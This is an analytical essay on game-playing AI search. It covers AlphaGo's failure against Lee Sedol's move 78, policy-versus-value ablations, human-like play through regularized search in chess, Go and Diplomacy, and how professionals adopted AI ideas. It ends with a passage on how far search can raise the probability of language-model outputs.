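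The low prior for move 78, the wedge, may have been a sound judgment. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, after a careful review, became convinced that the move "didn't actually work". AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead for Black in the continuation. Solomon still thought the move was Lee's best option because it was the most complicated and the most likely to draw a mistake. A policy can reasonably give little probability to a move that fails against correct play, but the search is then poorly prepared to punish it.

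An amateur experiment with Leela Zero, an open-source program trained by self-play, supports the same conclusion. Starting from the position before the wedge, the program never considered L11 in about five million simulations, although its prior was not trained on human games. When the experimenter placed the stone there, the program gave the same reply as AlphaGo, and a million simulations did not correct it. It departed from AlphaGo's play only at move 83. When the experimenter then let the program play both sides, Black still won. The experiment used a small network and a single game, but it shows that a program can both miss the wedge and answer it wrongly without training on human games.

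### Too little search, or a wrong value estimate?

During the game, Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, tweeted that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79, as WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reported. The program's evaluation did not reflect the mistake until around move 87. us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* (2016) reproduces his tweets from that day, including his explanation that he meant the output of the value network. That output was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

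A 70% chance for Black was not necessarily wrong when AlphaGo began to think about move 79. If L10 refutes the wedge, Black was ahead, and the number was reasonable. The suspect estimate is the one for the position after K10, which should have dropped if K10 was the losing mistake and did not drop for eight moves. (Some commentators thought AlphaGo's moves 83 and 85 were sound and gave Lee the lead only at move 92. On their analysis the estimate was less wrong than Hassabis's tweet suggests.)

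The failure may have occurred because the search spent too few simulations on the right lines, since their moves had low priors. Alternatively, the search may have reached the relevant positions, but the value estimates for them were inaccurate.

Pascutto gives an example of the first kind in Yamashita's thread. In one position from a Leela game, with Black to move, the policy gave 99.9% to one point and 0.1% to a second, and all other moves together rounded to zero. Leela judged the game lost and resigned, but one of those other moves, O16, would have won by half a point. Pascutto remarks that such a program would still miss the move with almost any evaluation plugged in, because the evaluator only scores positions the search visits. He reports that in practice the search does not visit moves with a prior below 0.1%, and that he regularly saw positions where one of them was the winning move,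 especially in tactical fights.

The problem grows with each unlikely move in a sequence. Suppose that punishing K10 takes three consecutive moves with priors of 1% each. Early in a search, while the visits still follow the priors, only about one simulation in a million will play all three. At that rate, a search of 3.6 million simulations would play the full sequence three or four times, and those results would be averaged with the results of other simulations.

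For the second kind, the same thread has an experiment by David Wu, who analyzed a Leela game to find where its evaluations went wrong. He built a position in which Black wins as long as one large white group stays dead. The value network gave White a 90% chance of winning, while the rollouts gave White between 3% and 10%, which was about right. According to Wu, the network seemed to count a fraction of the group's points for White, as if the group were probably dead, when the group would either live or die and that would decide the game. In an earlier version of the position, the rollouts had been badly wrong instead. AlphaGo's scores blended the value network's estimates with rollout results, so an error in either could have inflated them.

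Game 4 offers some evidence of a value error. AlphaGo chose moves 81, 83 and 85 with Lee's actual stones already on the board, and its evaluation stayed high throughout. One participant in Solomon's thread concluded from this that more time on move 79 would hardly have helped, because the consequences lay too deep for the search. But this evidence does not rule out a policy error. Each of those positions had its own improbable replies, and a policy that gave the key move too low a probability at move 79 could have done the same at move 81.

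In a June 2016 talk at Leiden University, Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones in the match, left open why AlphaGo mishandled move 78. According to notes on the video in wineandgolover's forum thread, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Huang asked on his game 4 slide whether the cause was a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the tree, or a weakness of the value network, with too few similar positions in its training set. He reported that the latest version had fixed the problem and played correctly after move 78. The note-taker had the impression that the fix was mostly more training.

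That fix doesn't show which explanation is right, because more training would normally change both networks. One report points to the policy network. Hideki Kato, another Go programmer, wrote in Yamashita's thread that Hassabis had said in a talk that the team used adversarial learning after the match to fill holes in the policy network, such as the one Lee's winning move had exposed. Soon after the match, Maddison told the University of Toronto that it was hard to tell which weakness led to the loss.

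The two explanations may also share a cause. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 hardly ever appears in the self-play games that trained AlphaGo's value network, so the positions that follow from it are rare there too. The policy's low probabilities for the wedge and moves like it could therefore explain both why the search left out the wedge during the match and why the value network had trained on what Huang called "too few similar positions". Nobody outside DeepMind can check this, but it fits how both networks were trained.

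KataGo's developer says that Go programs are strongest in smooth positions, with many reasonable moves and no sharp fights, and weakest in long tactical sequences that have to be exactly right. Move 37 was played in a smooth position. Its merit shows after a few moves, so a handful of visits can be enough for the value estimate to start attracting more. The fight after move 78 was sharp, and the value estimate becomes reliable there only at the end of a sequence that the priors make the search slow to follow. Both moves had a prior of 1 in 10,000, which was a minor obstacle to finding move 37 but perhaps a serious one to finding move 78.

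### What DeepMind published

In September 2016 DeepMind released commentaries on all five games. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten the year before, wrote them with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Garlock (2016) notes in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* that the commentaries include the assessments AlphaGo made during play.

Fan's (2016) commentary on game 5 in *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo's win rate at intervals, from 56% at move 26 to 92% at move 144, along with the time left on the clocks and diagrams of the lines AlphaGo preferred. When AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die around move 58, Fan checked the data, found that the win rate had barely moved, and concluded that the program was not confused the way it had been in game 4. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the win rate in game 4 also barely moved until move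 87.

A win rate is a result of the search that combines the contributions of the prior, the value network and the rollouts. The game 5 commentary contains no priors, visit counts or separate scores for the two evaluators, and such figures appear never to have been published for moves 37 and 79. In game 2, the visits and average scores of P10 and its nearest rival would show how large an advantage the value estimate had to supply. In game 4, the prior and visit count of L10 at move 79 would help explain the mistake. A few hundred visits would mean that the search neglected L10, while a few hundred thousand and a lower average than K10 would mean that the evaluation was wrong.

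## What happens to strength and style when the policy and the value estimate are separated or swapped?

AlphaGo worked best when its search prior and its value network were based on different policies. Without search, the policy improved by reinforcement learning won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people. Inside the search, the imitating policy made the better prior. But Silver and colleagues found that a value network trained to predict the results of the stronger policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitating policy. They gave no win rates for either swap, so we don't know how large the effects were.

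Their guess about the prior, that people consider a more varied set of promising moves, fits the arithmetic of PUCT. Suppose the imitating policy gives its favourite move 60% and a second move 10%. If the second move's default score equals the favourite's score, the search first tries the second move after about six simulations. If reinforcement learning has pushed the probabilities to 99.9% and 0.01%, that takes about 10,000 simulations. This concentration doesn't hurt a policy that plays without search, as long as its favourite is usually right, but it leaves a search with fewer alternatives to check. One could test the guess by flattening the stronger policy's probabilities until they are as spread out as the imitating policy's and repeating the comparison.

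### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament, at five seconds a move, between versions of AlphaGo that lacked one or more parts. The versions without the policy network took their priors from a much cruder policy that matches small patterns of stones. AlphaGo normally uses this policy only until the network's output arrives. The tournament therefore compares two priors under three evaluators. Results are given as Elo ratings, on which a 230-point gap means the stronger player wins about 79% of games.

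| Evaluator | Policy network as prior | Pattern-matching prior |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |

The better prior raised the rating by 522 to 959 points, depending on the evaluator. Swapping the evaluator changed the rating by up to 713 points with the better prior and up to 620 with the cruder one. By the swap test, both parts steer how well the system plays, at least over this range of replacements.

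The components' contributions to strength are not additive. Rollouts alone rated above the value network alone when the search used the policy network, but below it when the search used the pattern-matching prior. That reversal is based on few games, and the value-network version's 78% win rate in direct games against the rollout version has a confidence interval from 45% to 94%. The tournament also fixed the time per move rather than the number of simulations, and removing one network freed processors for the other.

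Other trials swapped only the policy network. The match version's network had 192 filters, a measure of its size, and took 4.8 milliseconds per position. A larger network that averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against it without search. Used as AlphaGo's prior, the larger network won only 5%, presumably because it took 55 milliseconds per position and so the search could examine far fewer positions. A smaller, faster network won 36% of games without search but 53% as a prior. Accuracy mattered when speed was equal. A network that received 4 kinds of information about the board instead of 48 predicted fewer human moves and won 15% of games as a prior.

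### Policy alone, value alone and both together

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the raw network played the move it gave the highest probability. The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015 rated 3,144 on the same scale, with its full search running on 176 graphics processors. The later policy was almost as strong without looking ahead as the earlier system was with search. But that policy learned from the program's own searches, which used value estimates, so its rating already includes much of what those estimates contributed.

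In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) separately rated the policy and the value estimate of two chess programs, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, which is built on the same design.

| Program | Policy alone | Value network alone | Both, with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

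The value network alone was stronger than the policy alone in both programs. The gap was wider on puzzles, where AlphaZero's value network solved 82% and its policy 56%. The comparison somewhat favours the value network, because choosing a move with it requires looking one move ahead and scoring the position after each of about 30 legal moves, while the policy processes the current position once.

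In their main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues collected positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a conventional search engine, spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion scored moves. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the scores. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. With no policy to propose moves, its strength depends entirely on the value predictions. The largest version reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In the tournament with other programs, its rating was 2,299, about the same as Leela's policy alone and about 400 points below the Stockfish setting that had produced its training data.

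Smaller models trained to predict move values solved 83% of test puzzles, while those trained to imitate Stockfish's best move solved 66%. But the value predictors had far more data, because each position supplies about 30 scored moves and only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues equalised the amount of data, most of the difference went away, so the result does not show that value prediction is a better way to store chess knowledge than a policy.

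Choosing moves by value alone also caused a weakness in overwhelmingly won positions. Many moves fell into the highest score category, so the program switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five, with no guarantee that it would continue the second plan on its next turn. To address this, the designers let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

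A network can do much of the work that would otherwise require search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, describes a network that correctly evaluated a fortress, a position the stronger side cannot break into, as drawn and found the only move that held it. Still, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17, which uses search, as the strongest engine.

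### More search against exact answers

Ratings compare programs with each other, so they cannot show whether a larger search brings a program closer to correct play. Husna and Müller (2025) tested this in *Analysing KataGo*, using Go endgame puzzles that a program can solve exactly. The hardest set has 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White wins each by half a point with perfect play. They tested KataGo with a strong and a weak network, first using the policy alone and then with searches of 100 to 102,400 visits.

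On the 22 problems, the strong network's policy chose a correct move 58% of the time, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 74%. The same search raised the weak network from 40% to 44%. Even with 102,400 visits, the weak network reached only about 60%, roughly the strong network's accuracy without search. Each network supplies both priors and values, so swapping networks changes both at once.

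More search steadily helped the weak network, but the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. Two of the puzzles show how this can happen. In the first, the only winning move is K1. The policy gave a high probability to J13 and a low one to F11, both losing moves. As the search grew, it moved away from J13, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to F11. The value estimates had outweighed the policy's prior, as PUCT allows, but in favour of another losing move. KataGo estimated every move's winning chance, including K1's, at below 40%.

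In the second puzzle, KataGo began to choose P9, a winning move, after about 1,600 visits, but switched to C5, a losing move, when it searched longer. The estimated winning chances of the losing moves stayed high throughout. As λ shrinks, tiny differences in value determine the move, and here those differences are mostly noise because the estimates do not distinguish winning moves from losing ones. Husna and Müller conclude that in several of these endgames, KataGo's choice of a correct move is more a matter of chance.

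The puzzles are unusually hard for KataGo because they contain many moves of almost equal value. On 126 easier positions from perfectly played games, the strong policy was right 94% of the time, and a 100-visit search was right 98% of the time. With 500 visits, KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of matches against the solver that began from such positions. Husna and Müller cite an earlier study of Leela Chess Zero, which found that deeper search was very effective in chess endgames overall, though in some positions a small search abandoned a correct move that the network had suggested.

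Every rated program here was strongest with a policy, a value estimate and a search, but how much each part adds depends on the search budget. A good prior makes a limited search far more productive. At large budgets, the quality of the value estimates limits strength, and extra simulations cannot correct an estimate that stays wrong throughout the tree.

### Human-like play in chess and Go

Researchers usually measure style by how often a program's first choice matches the move a person played. A program can score higher on this measure and still be the weaker player. Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player became stronger within 24 hours of training. Each player used a single network for both priors and values, so the comparison cannot show which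 of them made the self-taught player's moves less human.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) kept the networks fixed and changed only the weight of the prior. If the prior imitates people, PUCT's penalty for departing from it keeps the search close to human play, and the constant c sets how close. The chess experiments used Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of Lichess players at particular ratings, and the Go experiments used a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Each search ran 50 simulations. The table gives the share of human moves each version matched and how often it beat the same network without search. The chess figures are for the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999.

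| c | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: wins against no search | Go: human moves matched | Go: wins against no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Lowering c from 10 to 2 made the programs stronger and made them match more human moves. Below 2 they kept getting stronger but matched fewer human moves. In the formula for λ, reducing c from 2 to 0.5 has the same effect as running sixteen times as many simulations, so the last row gives a rough idea of how much weight the human prior would have in a larger search. The comparison is inexact because a larger search would also reach moves that 50 simulations never try.

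A little search improves the match with human moves, which suggests that the policy doesn't capture all of human style. People plan too, and a network that imitates their moves without searching misses some of this. The improvement was larger in games where people can think longer, which supports this reading. For players rated 1900 to 1999, search improved the match by about 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by about 2.2 in fifteen-minute games with extra time per move. Earlier researchers found that adding search to Maia made it much worse at predicting people's moves, but they used the settings of a standard engine.

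The value estimates in these experiments also came from human games, so none of the searches combined a human prior with a self-play evaluator. In Jacob and colleagues' test, KataGo, which uses self-play networks for both policy and value, matched only about 35% to 43% of professional moves, compared with 57.1% for the Go search that gave its human prior the least weight. Replacing the networks thus changed style much more than reducing the prior's weight did, though this comparison again changes both the policy and the value estimate at once.

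KataGo now offers a combination closer to a real swap. Its developer, David Wu, had run the chess and Go experiments for Jacob and colleagues. In 2024 he added a second network to KataGo that imitates human players of a chosen rank. The program can search with its self-play networks, then choose a move by multiplying the probability the imitation network gives each move by exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value the search found for that move and λ is a setting. When λ is very high, the program plays like the imitation network. When λ is near zero, it plays the move with the highest Q.

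Suppose the imitation network gives one move 60% and another 5%, and the search values the second move higher by 0.2, or ten percentage points of winning chance. Ignoring all other moves, the program plays the second move about 8% of the time at λ = 10, 18% at λ = 0.2, 50% at λ = 0.08 and practically always at λ = 0.02. The policy and the evaluator are the same in all four cases, so λ alone determines whether this system plays like a person or like a strong engine.

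### Conventions in Diplomacy

In chess and Go, an unfamiliar style does not hurt a program if its moves are good, but it can in Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and write down their orders at the same time, and a unit usually needs support from others to take a defended province. In the version researchers mostly use, called no-press, the players cannot talk. A supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so two allies need the same expectation about who attacks and who supports. Often either arrangement would work as long as both choose the same one.

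*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. A policy network proposes candidate orders, a value network scores the resulting positions, and a one-turn search looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, winning 87% of 26 games. It did much worse in the seven-player game when the other players weren't copies of itself. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11.0%, below the equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

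A DORA agent also did poorly among copies of DORA from a separate training run. A single agent from one run scored 7.5% against six from the other, and 3.2% with the runs reversed. Neither agent played in a human style, so a clash between machine and human styles cannot be the whole explanation. Each value network had learned what positions are worth when everyone follows the conventions of its own run, so its estimates were misleading when the other players followed different conventions.

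The same researchers then trained an agent whose policy and value networks both started from human games. During self-play they updated the value network, but a frozen copy of the human policy kept proposing the moves. This agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. Of the Diplomacy experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the policy while the value network still learns from self-play, but starting the value network from human games is a second difference. The network design explains little of the result, since SearchBot retrained with the newer design scored only 13.9%.

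In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) went further by building a model of human play into the search itself. Their agent, Diplodocus, is penalized for departing from a human-imitating policy during both training and play. They compared it with retrained versions of the earlier agents, all with the same network design, in games against a mixed population of programs.

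| Agent | Where human play enters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Nowhere | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point of both networks | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | The same, and a frozen human policy proposes moves in training games | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | A penalty for leaving human play in every search | 28% |

Starting from human play helped very little by itself. DNVI's policy predicted fewer and fewer human moves during training, while Diplodocus-High kept most of its accuracy and became stronger. A tournament with 62 people consisted of 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo and DORA ranked 32nd. Diplodocus-High's average score was 27% and DORA's was 13%, each with a standard error of about 4 points or less. That gap was large, but the margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus-High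 was better than the best people.

In Diplomacy, staying close to human play can add strength, at least against human-like opponents. Jacob and colleagues found this earlier on a smaller scale, using a fixed human policy and values trained on human play. A light penalty for departing from that policy raised the agent's score by about 5% and its match with human moves by about 6%, compared with the same kind of search without the penalty.

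Diplodocus also suggests that the value estimate can shape style as well as strength. When the agent predicts what all seven players will do, it assumes a mixture of strong and weak pulls towards human play. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with λ, the strength of that pull, set to 0.0001, so the human policy has almost no direct weight in its choice. Yet three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Its value network had learned from games in which everyone played in a broadly human way, so its values already reflected human conventions.

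## What did self-play search find that human players had not, and what did they adopt?

AlphaGo Zero started with random network weights and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, so its first policy contained no human habits. It learned to play by repeating one cycle. The best network so far played itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. Training moved the network's move probabilities towards the share of simulations in which each move was chosen, and its value estimate towards the actual winner. Silver and colleagues then matched the updated network against the best one over 400 games, and it took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. A three-day run produced 4.9 million self-play games.

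Training adds noise to the priors at the root, and a move with a very small prior depends on this noise for its first visit. The noise has a weight of one quarter in each prior and falls mostly on a few moves at a time. The improbable move in the PUCT example has a prior of 0.0001 and a true value 0.1 above the favourite's. On an almost empty board, the noise leads to a visit to this move within 1,600 simulations in about one search in ten. In most of those searches, the move then gets about half of the visits. Its average share over all searches is therefore about 5%, and training moves the prior towards that figure.

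| Round of training | Prior before the search | Average share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 54% |
| 3 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 83% | 94% |

These figures assume c = 2, a default score equal to the favourite's, a first visit that reveals the true value, and a network that learns the average share exactly. Real training is slower and less regular, but the direction of change still depends on the value gap. If both moves were worth the same, the visit shares would only follow the priors and their noise. By the fourth round, the policy favours the move before the search begins, so the search has little left to correct.

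AlphaGo Zero's value estimate started out as random as its policy. The only outside information in the training cycle was the result of each finished game, as decided by the rules, so every preference it acquired came from those results.

### Corner sequences and rook's pawns

Go players memorize many standard corner sequences, called joseki. Silver and colleagues recorded when five common joseki first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games, and which corner sequences the program played most at different stages of training. After 10 hours it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played the 3–3 invasion, which professionals also play. It later dropped this for a variation that professionals had not known. The program learned ladders, which are forced captures that can run across the whole board, much later in training, although human beginners learn them early. This is probably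 because the capture comes only at the end of a long sequence.

In a 3–3 invasion, a player enters the corner underneath an opponent's stone on the 4–4 point. The invader usually gets a small territory, and the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers generally advised waiting until other stones had made the wall less valuable, but self-play programs invade in the opening. Human players already knew the moves, but the early timing and the lower estimate of the wall's value were new.

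In chess, the usual opening advice is to control the centre, develop the pieces and bring the king to safety. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that AlphaZero tends to play on the flanks instead, with rook's-pawn advances such as a4 and h4. They also describe a position in which White has active pieces near Black's king and most players would capture on h5. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which they call the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

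The top choice of AlphaGo Zero's policy matched the professional's move in 49% of positions, or 51% for a larger network, compared with 54% for a network trained on human games. In chess, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations, though it was not trained on human games (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). These results suggest that Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, was exaggerating when he said after losing to AlphaGo in 2017 that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

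### What professionals changed

The largest study of what human players adopted is Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. It covers 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo estimated the winning chance after the human's move and after its own preferred move. A human move that left the winning chance two percentage points lower than KataGo's move scored 98 out of 100.

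Players' decision quality stayed almost flat for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. That move should come later as the database grows, but after 2016 players reached it earlier.

They then compared these novel moves with all others, controlling for the player and the move number. After the strong programs arrived, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points of winning chance and novel moves by about 1.11. On average, novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived, and were only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

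A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that helps. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the open-source programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review reports that quality of play began to rise when a free engine was released in early 2017 and levelled off less than two years later, about two percentage points higher, with considerably larger gains among younger players. The timing suggests that people learned mainly from a program they could use to analyse their own positions, and less from watching AlphaGo's games.

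Using KataGo as the judge is a weakness of Shin and colleagues' study. Someone who studies with a self-play program may pick up its preferences, including its mistakes, and another program of the same kind will score the change as improvement. I think this weakness is minor, because KataGo is far stronger than any of the players, and its mistakes in the opening are probably much smaller than theirs.

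In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found a more modest change. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the rate of change from year to year soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, and players had changed their openings far more in the early twentieth century.

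The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Beheim's measure compares each year with the previous one, so a low figure means only that players have stopped changing their openings, and they may well have kept what they adopted. His main measure also covers only the first two moves, and an early 3–3 invasion normally comes later, though a similar spike and return did appear in moves 3 to 5. Self-play programs seem to have changed how people continue familiar openings more than which openings they choose.

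### Memorised moves or better judgement?

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals could have produced much of this improvement by memorising what the programs play. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, and when those were removed, the remaining moves still showed a similar rise in quality. Players also got better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from program-against-program games to the database and dated them just before the strong programs arrived.

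Another of their tests is weaker. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before, so they argue that nobody could have memorised the best reply. The quality of play still rose between moves 21 and 50. But players memorise corner sequences (joseki) as well as whole games, and the same joseki can appear at move 5 in one game and move 30 in another, on an otherwise different board. Some of the later improvement may therefore be recall. The analysis also covers only the first 60 moves, where earlier work by some of the same researchers had found the learning concentrated, so an average over whole games would probably show a smaller gain.

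Schut and colleagues tested understanding more directly, by checking whether people could apply AlphaZero's ideas in positions they had not seen. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They compared the line the search favoured in each position with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activations that separated the favoured line from the rejected ones. They treated each direction they found as a candidate concept.

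To survive, a concept had to be teachable to a weaker version of AlphaZero. It also had to fit the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games. Four leading grandmasters, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

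| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The second set of positions was new, so they could not have improved by memorising moves. But the second set may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. At least one concept did not transfer. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards.

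"Correct" also meant matching AlphaZero's move, which is not always the best choice against a person. In one endgame AlphaZero forces an immediate draw, but the grandmaster objected that other moves also drew without risk and gave the opponent chances to go wrong.

The results therefore suggest that people can understand at least some of these ideas, even though human players did not habitually use them. The results cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only the concepts that had passed the teaching stage, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

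### Shin Jinseo's two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

The conditions favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) valued his two-stone handicap at about 17 points. He had five hours a game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game he chose a long, standard corner sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. For the third, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he planned to avoid fights and hold secure territory. The same article put his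 starting lead at 18.5 points.

On those figures, KataGo outplayed Shin by about 12 points in the second game and 7 in the third, not enough to overcome the handicap. The South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals, so the result may reflect real human progress. But three games are a small sample, and nobody has a comparable series from before 2016. Shin's success also owed much to his strategy of avoiding the long fights where calculation matters most, which is sensible with a large lead but would not win an even game.

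### Evaluator, search or retrained prior?

In self-play, the search examines a rare move, and the evaluator's value estimates lead the search to prefer it. Once training has stored that preference in the policy, the program no longer depends on the evaluator in the same way. Swapping the evaluator at that point might not change the move, even though the policy would never have come to favour it without the earlier value estimates. KataGo's high prior for move 37 is an example of such a learned preference.

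A policy needs very little training to learn an idea that search has found. In Schut and colleagues' filtering stage, weaker AlphaZero networks learned only by imitating the stronger policy on a small set of positions, without search or a value estimate. After 50 passes through the examples, they chose the stronger network's move as often as a network would after 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play training.

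The same paper gives a rough measure of where the new material appears in the network. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games, and counted the independent directions in its activations. In the last layer that the policy and value outputs share, its own games produced 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. In the policy branch, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The first layer of the value branch can have at most 64 directions, and both sets of games reached that limit, so the count cannot show whether the value estimate distinguishes things in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human ones.

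A program that starts from human games can also surpass human players. AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's learning method but began from human games, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master in 89 of 100 games. The two programs also differed in their inputs and use of rollouts, so we cannot tell from that score how much the human starting point held Master back.

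## Does a language-model proposer confine search to what its training would already produce?

AlphaGo Master started from human games and went on to beat the best human players, partly because a Go search can eventually reach any legal move, however low its prior. A search over a language model's reasoning can reach only the steps the model writes, so an evaluator can't select any others. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) accepts this limit and describes its method as "a selector, not a creator".

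A language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so it is hard to defend the literal claim, which some people make, that searching with one can only return what the model would have produced anyway. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that such a model would solve every problem if it had unlimited samples. Some answers are strictly excluded when developers cut off unlikely words. A common setting keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and no amount of sampling brings back the rest. Otherwise, the limit is how far a finite search can raise the probability of an answer that the model rarely gives.

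### How far selection can raise a probability

If a model gives a particular complete answer with probability p, the chance that N samples include it, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is never more than N · p. Best-of-N sampling can therefore make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, however good the evaluator is.

Choosing step by step makes the bound much looser. Suppose that at each of T steps, the model writes k candidates and the evaluator picks one. By the same argument, each choice can make a particular step at most k times as likely. The probability of a whole path is the product of its step probabilities, so the search can make a path up to k^T times as likely. Hong and colleagues give this formula for a tree, but they treat it as the same effect as the much smaller k-fold increase from k complete samples.

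Suppose a search runs for 20 steps with 8 candidates at each. At every step, the model writes a routine continuation with probability 7/8 and an unusual one with probability 1/8, and the evaluator always prefers the unusual one. Without search, the model takes the unusual step all 20 times with probability (1/8)^20, or about 10^-18, and the routine step all 20 times with probability of about 7%. The k^T bound would allow search to raise the probability of the unusual path to 1. The actual probability is lower because, at each step, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the eight random samples is unusual.

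| Method | Steps the model writes | Chance of the all-unusual path |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 20 | about 1 in 10^18 |
| Best of 8 complete answers | 160 | about 7 in 10^18 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each step | 160 | about 1 in 4,500 |
| Best of 32 candidates at each step | 640 | about 3 in 4 |

Even when the search misses the complete path, its answer is very different from what the model usually produces. The model alone averages 2.5 unusual steps out of 20, while the search with eight candidates averages about 13. The model alone would take 13 or more in only about 6 of every 100 million answers.

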